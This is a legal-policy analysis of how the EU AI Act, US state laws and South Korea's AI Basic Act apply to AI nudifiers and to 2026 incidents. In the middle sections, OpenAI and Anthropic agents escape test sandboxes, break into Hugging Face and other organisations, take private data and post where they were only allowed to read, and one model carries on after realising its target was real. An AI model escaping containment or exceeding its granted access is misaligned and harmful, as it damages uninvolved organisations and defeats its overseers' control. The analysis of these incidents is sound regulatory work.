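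*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings, which record only the uploader's promise and don't involve the person in the photo. None of the ten sites tested with a realistic AI-generated picture rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

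The test is limited because the picture showed nobody real, so the nude versions were not prohibited material. But nothing suggests that the sites checked whether the person was real. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or set up a legal way to test the sites with pictures donated by real people.

A general image generator is harder to judge. Grok would almost certainly have failed the new test in January 2026, because ordinary users could get the images with simple requests and no technical changes. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

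The restrictions of 14 January make the later position less certain. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician still accessible on Grok.com. Hosting old images does not breach Article 5, which covers generating and manipulating them. Clubic also reported that guides to getting around the restrictions were publicly available. This is more relevant because, under recital 12, providers are expected to respond when people circumvent their safeguards. If such guides still worked after 2 December and xAI had done nothing about them, it would be in a weak position. The evidence from June is too early to show whether that is the case.

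A provider also has to decide how its filter will recognise an identifiable person. Blocking every request to remove clothing from an uploaded photo is probably the sensible choice for most general products, although it would also block people who want to edit pictures of themselves. A more permissive filter would have to establish who is in the photo and whether they have agreed, and the photo doesn't reliably show either.

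With an open-weight model, one company can build the capability and another can sell it. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the undressing sites sent photos to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Each site's operator is the provider of its undressing system, so the ban applies to the operator even if it never trained a model.

The model's maker is probably outside the ban if it published only the weights, because Article 5 concerns AI systems. The ban could apply if the maker also offered a website or a ready-to-run program for editing photos. The act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. The maker would then have to consider whether people could produce such images without significant technical modification. Very little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. If such fine-tuning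 counts as significant modification, the maker can rely on refusals that others can easily remove. Otherwise, almost any capable open image system might breach the ban unless its maker had taken other precautions.

Recital 12 allows a compromise, because it ties the assessment of corrective measures to how the provider released the system, including as open source. The maker can do little once others have copies, so it would be reasonable to judge an open release mainly on the steps the maker took beforehand, such as removing sexual images from the training data and testing how easily fine-tuning restores the ability to generate them. But a maker that publishes only the weights of a model trained with less than 10^25 operations seems to have no duty under the AI Act to take these steps. The duty falls on the app's operator, who may be anonymous and outside the EU.

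### What the deployer is liable for

A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. This test applies whether the system was built for that purpose, lacked safeguards or had safeguards that the deployer got around. A gossip website that used a general image generator to make a fake nude of a singer would be liable even if the generator's provider had done everything right.

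Using a badly protected system lawfully does not breach Article 5, and neither does generating a nude by accident. If an advertising agency asks for a picture of an actor on a beach and the generator unexpectedly returns a nude, the agency has not breached Article 5, although publishing the picture could break other laws.

The rule on deployers does not cover most of the people who made the images on X. The act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who uses it to undress a classmate in a photo is probably not a deployer. Recital 15 still allows prosecution under criminal law, including laws based on the EU directives on child sexual abuse and violence against women. Victims can also use national remedies for breaches of privacy or image rights. The AI Act mainly regulates the supplier, which is sensible when one product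 can make 200,000 images a day.

### The overlap with the Digital Services Act

Under Article 75(1)(b), the AI Office alone supervises the provider of an AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. X is such a platform, so this covers Grok on X. Grok.com is less obviously part of X, but the AI Office can supervise it under Article 75(1)(a) because the same corporate group makes the model and the chatbot. Before the omnibus became law, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that one national regulator said the division of work with the AI Office was not yet fully defined. The final text makes that division fairly clear for Grok. National authorities still supervise undressing sites built on other companies' models.

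The Digital Services Act and the AI Act cover different parts of the problem. If a user has Grok undress someone in a private chat and never shares the picture, the main issue is Article 5 of the AI Act. If a user makes the picture with another app and posts it on X, the main issue for X is how it manages illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Both laws apply fully when Grok makes the picture and publishes it on X.

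Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The objection is strong for Grok on X, because X already had to assess and reduce the risks from functions it added. It is weaker for the undressing sites. The Digital Services Act imposes its systemic-risk duties only on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Mantzarlis reports that the sites together had 6.3 million EU visits in October 2026. The Commission can still act against them indirectly. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

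Recital 32 makes the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for an AI system inside a very large platform. The regulator starts with the platform's risk assessment, the measures it took and the independent audit. The Commission staff who enforce that law may ask the AI Office whether an AI Act prohibition applies.

This order spares the platform a second general risk assessment, but it works badly if the first one leaves out the AI system. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The AI Office can investigate a suspected breach of Article 5 at any time after the system is on the market, because recital 32 does not require it to wait for the platform's assessment.

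The recital also bars regulators from using information obtained under one law to enforce the other unless the company agrees. Although both teams are in the Commission, the AI Office might have to request the same test results again under its own powers if X refused. This protects the company from having documents it gave for one purpose used for another, but it reduces the work saved by having a single institution in charge.

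### Two fines for the same conduct

Breaching Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaching the high-risk or model duties. The maximum under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

EU law limits how far authorities can add these penalties together when they punish the same conduct. The principle of *ne bis in idem* protects people and companies from being punished twice for the same offence, and it can apply to large administrative fines as well as criminal sentences. But in its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the Court of Justice accepted two sets of proceedings on the same facts if the laws had different aims, the overlap was predictable, the authorities coordinated and the total penalty was proportionate.

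Under Recital 32, authorities should similarly take into account any fine already imposed on the same provider for the same conduct by a final decision, so that the total matches the seriousness of the breaches. Suppose the Commission fined the company €400 million under the Digital Services Act for letting its chatbot publish undressed pictures, and the AI Office later thought that the missing filter deserved €500 million under Article 5. The AI Office would have to consider the earlier fine, but the recital gives no formula and does not require it to subtract the full €400 million. The company would argue that both cases concerned the same missing filter. The AI Office could reply that making the pictures and spreading them are separate failures, which would be more convincing if many of the pictures had never appeared on the platform.

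Recital 15 applies the same principle to criminal law. If a member state's penalties for breaching the ban are criminal in nature, its authorities must make sure they do not punish someone twice for conduct a criminal court has already dealt with.

The two EU laws do not overlap for the images of January 2026, because the ban cannot apply to images made before it existed. The Commission can fine X for that period only under the Digital Services Act. The laws could overlap if Grok continued to produce and publish such images after 2 December, but the AI Office would then have to separate the new conduct from any already punished in the older case.

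## AI agents that cause harm during testing, before release

Grok was already available to the public when people used it to undress others in photos. In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. Most duties in the AI Act begin when a company supplies a model or system to someone else, so it is unclear how far the act covers harm caused during such tests.

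### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's fuller account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes earlier warnings. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The company closed some of the routes in early July and resumed testing, but the agents got out again within days and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July. The agents obtained some private data and used accounts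 on four other services. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and found no effect on its own customers' data.

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three unnamed organisations. The earliest break-in happened in April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real computers.

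Anthropic had told the models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' training. The research model stopped once it had worked out that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on.

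A third case became public in September. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had posted about 18,000 messages on a German developers' website that they were only allowed to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which legal duty the report was meant to satisfy.

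Most information about these events comes from the companies responsible, but two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published a report.

### The Commission's questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after all these break-ins. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

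OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In October it asked both companies for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

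Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). However, MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the act needed an update to cover models still in testing.

### Why the rules on systems probably do not apply

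The duties for systems begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or the company using it itself, for its intended purpose. A hacking test on a company's own servers is neither. Even after release, the high-risk duties apply to a general agent only if its intended purpose includes a listed use such as recruitment.

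Article 2(8) explicitly exempts research, testing and development of a model or system from the act before it is on the market or in service. This is sensible for most products, because a company cannot show that a hiring tool is accurate until it has built and tested it. Article 55 requires the makers of systemic-risk models to test them with simulated attacks. But the exemption works well only if the tests affect nobody outside the company.

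Companies covered by the exemption must still comply with other laws, including data-protection law and national laws against hacking. In the United States, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

OpenAI could also try to claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) analyses this exemption separately from the one for product-oriented research. A commercial AI company would struggle to meet the "solely" condition, because what it learns from a research model usually helps it build the next product.

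### Whether an escape is testing in real-world conditions

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If an integrator tests an unfinished recruitment tool on 500 applicants for a real vacancy, the act still applies, because the tool's rankings could prevent someone from getting the job. Article 60 sets conditions for such tests of high-risk systems, including an approved test plan, registration, consent from the people involved and a normal limit of six months.

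An agent that escapes from a closed test is much harder to classify, and MLex describes the legal position as unclear.

One argument for treating the escapes as real-world testing is that they had real effects on Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's cases, none of which had agreed to take part in any test. The argument is slightly stronger against Anthropic, because its test environment had a live internet connection from the beginning, whatever the company believed. If a company could keep the exemption because it had failed to notice an open connection, it would have less reason to check for one. OpenAI had sealed its environment, but its staff saw agents get around the seal in May, so by July it had some reason to know its tests could reach real systems.

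The companies' best answer is that Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect reliable data and check that the system meets the act's requirements. Both companies were measuring hacking ability in what they thought were closed environments, and nobody intended the agents to attack real organisations, so neither was doing the kind of testing the article defines. The conditions in Article 60 also make little sense for an accident, because a company cannot register a break-in beforehand, or ask the victims for consent, if it does not know the break-in will happen.

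The companies probably have the stronger argument, because the definition describes a planned kind of test. Even if they lost, the Commission would still have to find a duty they had breached. The duties for systems begin when a system is supplied, and Article 60 covers high-risk systems. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, adds that the act's definition of a general-purpose model separately excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

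### Why the rules on models may still apply

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports the Commission's own theory, which an anonymous Commission official explained in an interview with the broadcaster Euronews. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but argued that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the break-in there did affect customers in the EU.

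Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

Scannell is right that the official's theory is weak. A company whose agent breaks into a server has not supplied anything to the server's owner. The Commission has a better argument for some of the models, but that argument depends on whether the company had released them.

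Article 2(8) exempts only work done before release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, and a model of its size almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train. Article 55 requires the maker of such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, as well as from its sale and use.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines support a broad reading of this duty. Under them, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes all the maker's later work on it, before and after release. Under the code of practice, signatories should assess risks, protect the model and track serious incidents throughout that life. The code also covers sabotage by the model itself. The European Commission adds that makers of systemic-risk models have to consider a model's autonomy and its use in agents. OpenAI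 therefore probably had to consider whether Sol could get out of a test, even though the test was internal.

**Models that a company plans to release.** Some duties begin before release. For example, the duty to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations can arise before training ends. Signatories to the code also evaluate a model at several points during development. If a company later releases the model, the Commission can reasonably examine how the company managed the risks beforehand. Companies can reply that Article 2(8) covers this period, and that the Commission may therefore use pre-release tests to judge the released model but cannot penalise the company for the tests themselves.

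The rules on models are weakest for models that a company never releases. A company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so a model that stays inside the company seems to have no provider. The guidelines on a model's whole life do not help much if nobody has the duties that apply throughout it. This creates an odd incentive, because a company that cancels a model after a serious escape may have fewer duties for it than one that goes on to sell it.

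OpenAI's research model appears to be in this position, but the Commission has two possible ways around the problem. The first is its rule that versions from the same pre-training run are one model. If OpenAI built the research model on the same pre-training run as Sol, the research model was legally an unreleased version of a model already on the market. OpenAI has described the two as comparable in scale, which does not establish whether they share a pre-training run, but the AI Office could ask OpenAI.

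Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the rules on models do not apply to a model that its maker uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The guidelines therefore treat a model as being on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU.

A model used only in hacking tests is unlikely to be essential to any product, but one that runs part of a commercial service in the background could be. If an AI company used an unreleased model to rank its own job applicants, that would affect their rights, so the rules on models would apply. From December 2027, the company would also have the high-risk duties. The Commission could argue that a break-in that exposes personal data affects people's rights too, but this argument is weaker because the recital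 seems to be about planned uses.

| Model | Status | Do the EU rules on models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On the market | Probably |
| OpenAI's research model | OpenAI never intended to release it | Doubtful, unless it shares a pre-training run with a released model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 | Commercial models | Probably, if Anthropic had released them in the EU before the tests; disputed if not |
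| Anthropic's research model | Internal | Doubtful, for the same reason as OpenAI's |

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. This is fair for the research model but less convincing for Sol. OpenAI notified the EU about the break-in under the act, according to the title of an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but a cautious company might do this without accepting that it had to.

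### What the Commission would have to prove

An escape alone does not prove a breach of Article 55. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Investigators would therefore need to establish what each company had assessed before the tests and whether its precautions were reasonable.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the problem in early July did not know how serious the activity seen in May was. OpenAI already used software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as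 they ran could have revealed the problem sooner.

The July incidents happened before the Commission could fine model makers, so the companies could argue that fining them for those incidents would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found weaknesses that continued after 2 August, or if a company gave it incomplete or misleading answers.

The act does not impose conflicting duties on the companies, although they could also argue that it does. To find out what a model can do, they have to switch off some of the safeguards that its customers get, which makes the model more dangerous during the test. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software around its ChatGPT product cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test by a factor of more than 100. A test with those protections would have been safer, but it would have measured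 the product rather than the model's full ability. This makes tests difficult to design, but a company can leave the safeguards off and still isolate the test, monitor it and stop it when something goes wrong.

Huxiu suggests that the law may develop a new category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or evaluating a model. These companies would have to monitor the model's reasoning, isolate their networks and report security incidents. A narrow version would be a good amendment to the EU act. It could apply from the start of training to any company that expects to cross 10^25 operations, which would spare universities and small firms. Other duties, such as publishing a summary of training data, could still begin at release.

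Both companies have now promised to strengthen many of these precautions anyway, which partly answers the main objection, that more rules would slow down the safety tests regulators want companies to do. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October and gave the Commission another reason to act. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's members warned that leading companies had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. A voluntary system depends on companies looking for such incidents and admitting to them. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

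### Previews, trials and comparison sites

Many models reach people outside the company before their official launch. Under the AI Act, a company makes a model or system available when it supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, regardless of the launch date or whether it charges.

| Practice | Rules on the model | Rules on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Employees test the model on the company's servers | Disputed before release | Exempt |
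| An outside laboratory tests it for the company | Probably the same as an internal test | Probably exempt |
| Selected customers use a private preview in their work | Probably apply | Apply according to the system's intended purpose |
| The company gives the new model to a small share of its chatbot's users | Apply | Apply according to the chatbot's intended purpose |
| Visitors to a public website compare answers from unnamed models | Probably apply | The website's operator may be the provider |

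A private preview can be either a test or a supply. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This would look much like outside testing if ENISA only evaluated the model, but if ENISA used it to find weaknesses in its own computers, Anthropic would have supplied a working tool. A preview is hard to describe as a test when customers pay for it and rely on the results.

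Suppose the maker of a hiring chatbot tests a new model by giving it to 5% of the employers that use the chatbot. Those employers rank real applicants with the new model, so the company has supplied it, however small the share. From December 2027, the company would have to either treat the change like any other replacement of the model or meet the conditions for real-world testing. It could avoid both requirements by running the new model on old applications and showing the results only to its own staff.

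Public comparison sites are harder to classify. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. For the model's maker this is an experiment, but the visitor is using the model free of charge, and the maker gets commercially useful information in return. The maker could argue that it is not yet a provider, because the act defines a provider as someone who supplies a model under its own name or trademark. This argument should probably fail, because it would let a company avoid Article 55 by hiding its name. The website's operator, which built the interface, is more likely to be the provider of the system. It has few duties beyond transparency unless it offers the site for a sensitive use such as comparing CVs.

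### Internal use under three US state laws

California's SB 53 directly addresses internal use of AI models. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law when it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

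This would cover a research model like OpenAI's if it was above the threshold, whether or not the company planned to sell it. The California law is also clearer about previews. Giving a model to outsiders does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

But SB 53 requires less than Article 55. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that these break-ins came close to either threshold. A developer could therefore follow its framework and still pay little attention to smaller break-ins. The law also requires the developer to describe its precautions but sets no minimum standard for isolating tests. Some public disclosures are due only when the developer deploys a model.

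New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's approach, including on internal use, but gives developers less time to report incidents. Developers should be able to reuse most of their California internal-use assessments in New York.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check. According to Huxiu, its triggers expressly include development, and it combines assessments of internal use with annual independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company that promises to monitor its agents also monitors them during internal hacking tests. OpenAI's monitoring was missing during such tests. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors see the test records or only the company's written procedures.

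## South Korea: large-compute duties and high-impact duties in one act

South Korea, like the EU, puts both kinds of duty in a single act, but one ministry enforces all of them and the act divides companies differently. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its English name varies. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), notes that "Basic Act" would be more literal.

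Much of the detail is outside the act. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 drafts, describes four layers. The act creates the duties, a presidential decree implements them, notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT specify how to comply, and non-binding guidelines add checklists, examples and forms.

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park 2026) shows that the ministry used the lower layers to narrow the act considerably. Park teaches law at Seoul National University and belongs to the presidential AI council, which wants to amend the act, so the paper partly argues for the council's position.

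### Three sets of duties

| Duties | Articles | Trigger | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | Generative AI or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a product runs on such AI; label generated output; mark deepfakes clearly |
| Safety | 32 | At least 10^26 operations of training compute, plus two further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to safety accidents; send the results to the ministry |
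| High-impact | 33–35 | A listed use that could seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights | Check whether the system is high-impact; manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records; try to assess the effect on fundamental rights |

Article 32 is capability-triggered, and Articles 33 to 35 are deployment-triggered. Article 31 mixes the two, since it applies to generative AI regardless of use and to high-impact AI because of its use.

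The transparency duties will probably affect more recruitment tools than the other two sets of duties. If a tool uses a language model to write a reason for each applicant's rank, it runs on generative AI, and its supplier must disclose this to the employer. The generated text also needs a label, but neither the disclosure nor the label reaches the applicant. Under the decree, a line in the contract, the manual or the interface is enough for the disclosure. A logo on the screen is enough for the label while the recruiter reads the results inside the tool. If the recruiter downloads them, the file needs a mark that either people or machines can read, and a machine-readable mark must come with at least one visible or audible notice.

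### The compute threshold and two further conditions

Article 32 leaves the threshold to the decree, which sets three conditions:

- the system's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- its level of risk could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

A system must meet all three at once, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains.

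When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations. Park cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but calls such figures speculative and does not claim that either model meets the other two conditions. Newer models have since overtaken both, so Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 might now meet the first condition but not the second.

The newest American models are better candidates. They are state of the art by any definition, and a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, could plausibly affect public safety on a large scale. Some systems therefore probably meet all three conditions, but the ministry does not appear to have named any, and developers rarely publish their training compute.

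The advantage of the second condition is that a Korean system can leave the category as the technology advances, whereas the EU's fixed compute threshold covers more old models every year. The disadvantages are that an ageing system does not become safer when a better one appears, and that its developer has to judge when it is no longer "state of the art".

The act's 10^26 threshold refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training, but it is often mistaken for a speed. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines a high-performance system as one capable of 10^26 operations per second, and ZwillGen's summary also includes "per second". About 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a year would perform 10^26 operations in total, but performing that many every second would take about 320 billion chips.

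South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is below the Korean threshold. Crossing the EU threshold creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut, whereas crossing the Korean one meets only one of three conditions. The Korean rule also covers AI systems of any kind, not only general-purpose models. California's SB 53 is a closer match because it also uses 10^26.

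### Which hiring tools are high-impact

The act defines high-impact AI by a list of areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport and student assessment. The list also includes judgements or evaluations that have a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as employment and loan assessments. Under that wording, a tool that ranks job applicants seems clearly covered.

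The ministry's guideline on what counts as high-impact is much narrower. Park lists its hiring category as "fully automated hiring" and finds that the guideline largely excludes uses in which a person takes part in the decision. The ministry has said that few uses other than highly automated cars currently qualify, and that the rules target future risks. Park describes the 22 January version of the guideline. The ministry revised it a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026).

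On this reading, the recruitment tool is usually outside Articles 33 to 35, because it gives a recruiter a ranked list and the recruiter decides whom to interview. The EU Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement in roughly the opposite way.

The ministry's limit is hard to defend when a recruiter reads only the top of the list, because the tool alone then rejects everyone below it. The act's definition does not include the words "fully automated", and the guideline does not bind the courts, so a rejected applicant could argue that the tool is high-impact. An unsure supplier can ask the ministry for a ruling but does not have to.

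The high-impact duties therefore matter for this tool only when an employer lets it reject people without anyone reading their applications, or when a court declines to follow the guideline.

### Developers, AI-using businesses and users

The act regulates two kinds of "AI business operators". A developer develops AI and provides it to others. An AI-using business uses a developer's AI to offer an AI product or service. A company can be both. The law firm Shin & Kim gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as an example of an AI-using business.

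The term "AI-using business" is misleading, because it doesn't cover an employer that screens applicants with AI. The ministry treats such an employer as a user, meaning someone who receives an AI product or service, and users have no duties under the act. The ministry also treats a studio that makes a video with OpenAI's Sora as a user. The government has also said that someone who generates images as a hobby is not a business operator, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*.

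These roles do not match the EU's provider and deployer, as Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) warns. The act also puts nearly all its duties on business operators in general. The division between the two kinds comes mostly from the ministry's rules, which Park sets out in detail:

| Duty | Developer | AI-using business | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI and label its output | No | Yes | No |
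| Large-compute safety | Yes | No | No |
| Check whether the system is high-impact | Yes | No | No |
| Manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prepare the grounds for explaining results, and an overview of the training data | Yes | No | No |
| Set up and carry out a policy for explaining results | No | Yes | No |
| Try to assess the effect on fundamental rights | No | Yes | No |

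Park illustrates this with an example in which one company develops a hiring tool, a start-up resells it, an employer uses it and an applicant applies. The first company counts as both a developer and an AI-using business, and the start-up counts as an AI-using business. Both have to protect the user, which is the employer. The applicant is an "affected person", a category the act names but directly protects only through the impact assessment.

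The employer can protect itself by contract, but the applicant has no contract with anyone in the chain. Park thinks the ministry's reading is wrong as well as unwise, because a business that provides services "by use of" AI is more naturally read as a deployer and because the drafters modelled the act on EU law. The ministry's reason was practical, since counting every company that works with AI would have spread the rules across the whole economy.

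The ministry's *High-Impact AI Business Operator Duty Guideline* (2026), the main practical text on Article 34, partly compensates for this. According to Park, it recommends taking affected people into account when they are not the users, as in hiring. But the act provides no clear basis for this recommendation, so a supplier that ignored applicants' interests would have a fair defence.

### When a developer's work counts for the business downstream

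Under Article 27(3) of the decree, an AI-using business counts as having taken any of the first three measures in Article 34 that its supplier has already taken. Those measures are managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. The rule does not apply if the business has made a significant functional change, such as markedly changing the system's purpose.

In Park's chain, the start-up that resells the hiring tool unchanged benefits most from this rule. If the developer has a risk management plan for the tool, the start-up can adopt that plan as its own, but it gets credit only for what the developer did. The rule does not cover the other two measures, so the start-up still has to arrange human oversight and keep its own records.

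A change is significant if the result is no longer recognisably the same AI. The duty guideline lists performance, safety, purpose, field of use and reliability as factors to weigh together. A new logo would not be a significant change, but it almost certainly would be significant if a tool tested on applications for warehouse jobs were sold as a way to choose which current staff to dismiss.

Under the same guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system has changed the AI's purpose significantly, so it becomes a high-impact developer and cannot rely on the model maker's compliance. The EU act has a similar rule but also releases the original provider of a repurposed system from its duties as that system's provider. Park finds no equivalent release in South Korea, and no clear answer on whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact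 duties.

Under Article 27(4), an AI-using business can ask the developer for the material it needs to comply, and the developer must "make efforts" to cooperate. The EU's requirement is far stronger, because a supplier that refuses to make a written agreement with an integrator risks a large fine. A Korean integrator whose request goes unanswered would have to show that the developer made no effort to cooperate.

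### The recruitment tool in three arrangements

In arrangement 1, one AI company makes both the model and the tool. It is both a developer and an AI-using business, so it has every duty that applies to the product and cannot pass any of them to the employer. If its model meets the three conditions of Article 32 and the tool rejects applicants automatically, all three sets of duties apply to it.

A foreign company may also need a representative in South Korea, for example if its annual turnover is at least 1 trillion won or if it averaged a million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year. The US International Trade Administration advises American software companies without a Korean office to check this requirement.

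In Arrangement 2, the model's maker is a developer and has the safety duties if its system meets the conditions. The integrator becomes the developer of a high-impact system and is also an AI-using business, because it offers a service built on someone else's AI. It therefore has to manage risks, explain rankings and protect users, largely without the maker's help. It should still be able to request material under Article 27(4), since it remains an AI-using business after becoming a developer.

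It is less clear whether the integrator also takes on the safety duties. Article 32 covers a system based on the cumulative compute used to train it, and the recruitment tool is a system that contains the large model. On a literal reading, the integrator could be responsible for the safety of a model that it can access only over the internet. A more sensible reading leaves those duties with the model's maker, the only company able to monitor the model across all its uses. The decree's third condition may lead to the same result, because a tool that only ranks applicants carries little of the risk that makes the largest models dangerous. However, that condition also takes fundamental rights into account.

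In arrangement 3, suppose the open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the integrator's fine-tuning takes 1.8 × 10^21. The fine-tuning adds less than a thousandth of one per cent, but the cumulative total for the integrator's version is still above the threshold. The EU's one-third rule would keep such an integrator out of the model duties. The wording of Article 32 contains no similar rule, and the integrator has its own copy of the model and can change it, so the question is harder to dismiss here than in arrangement 2.

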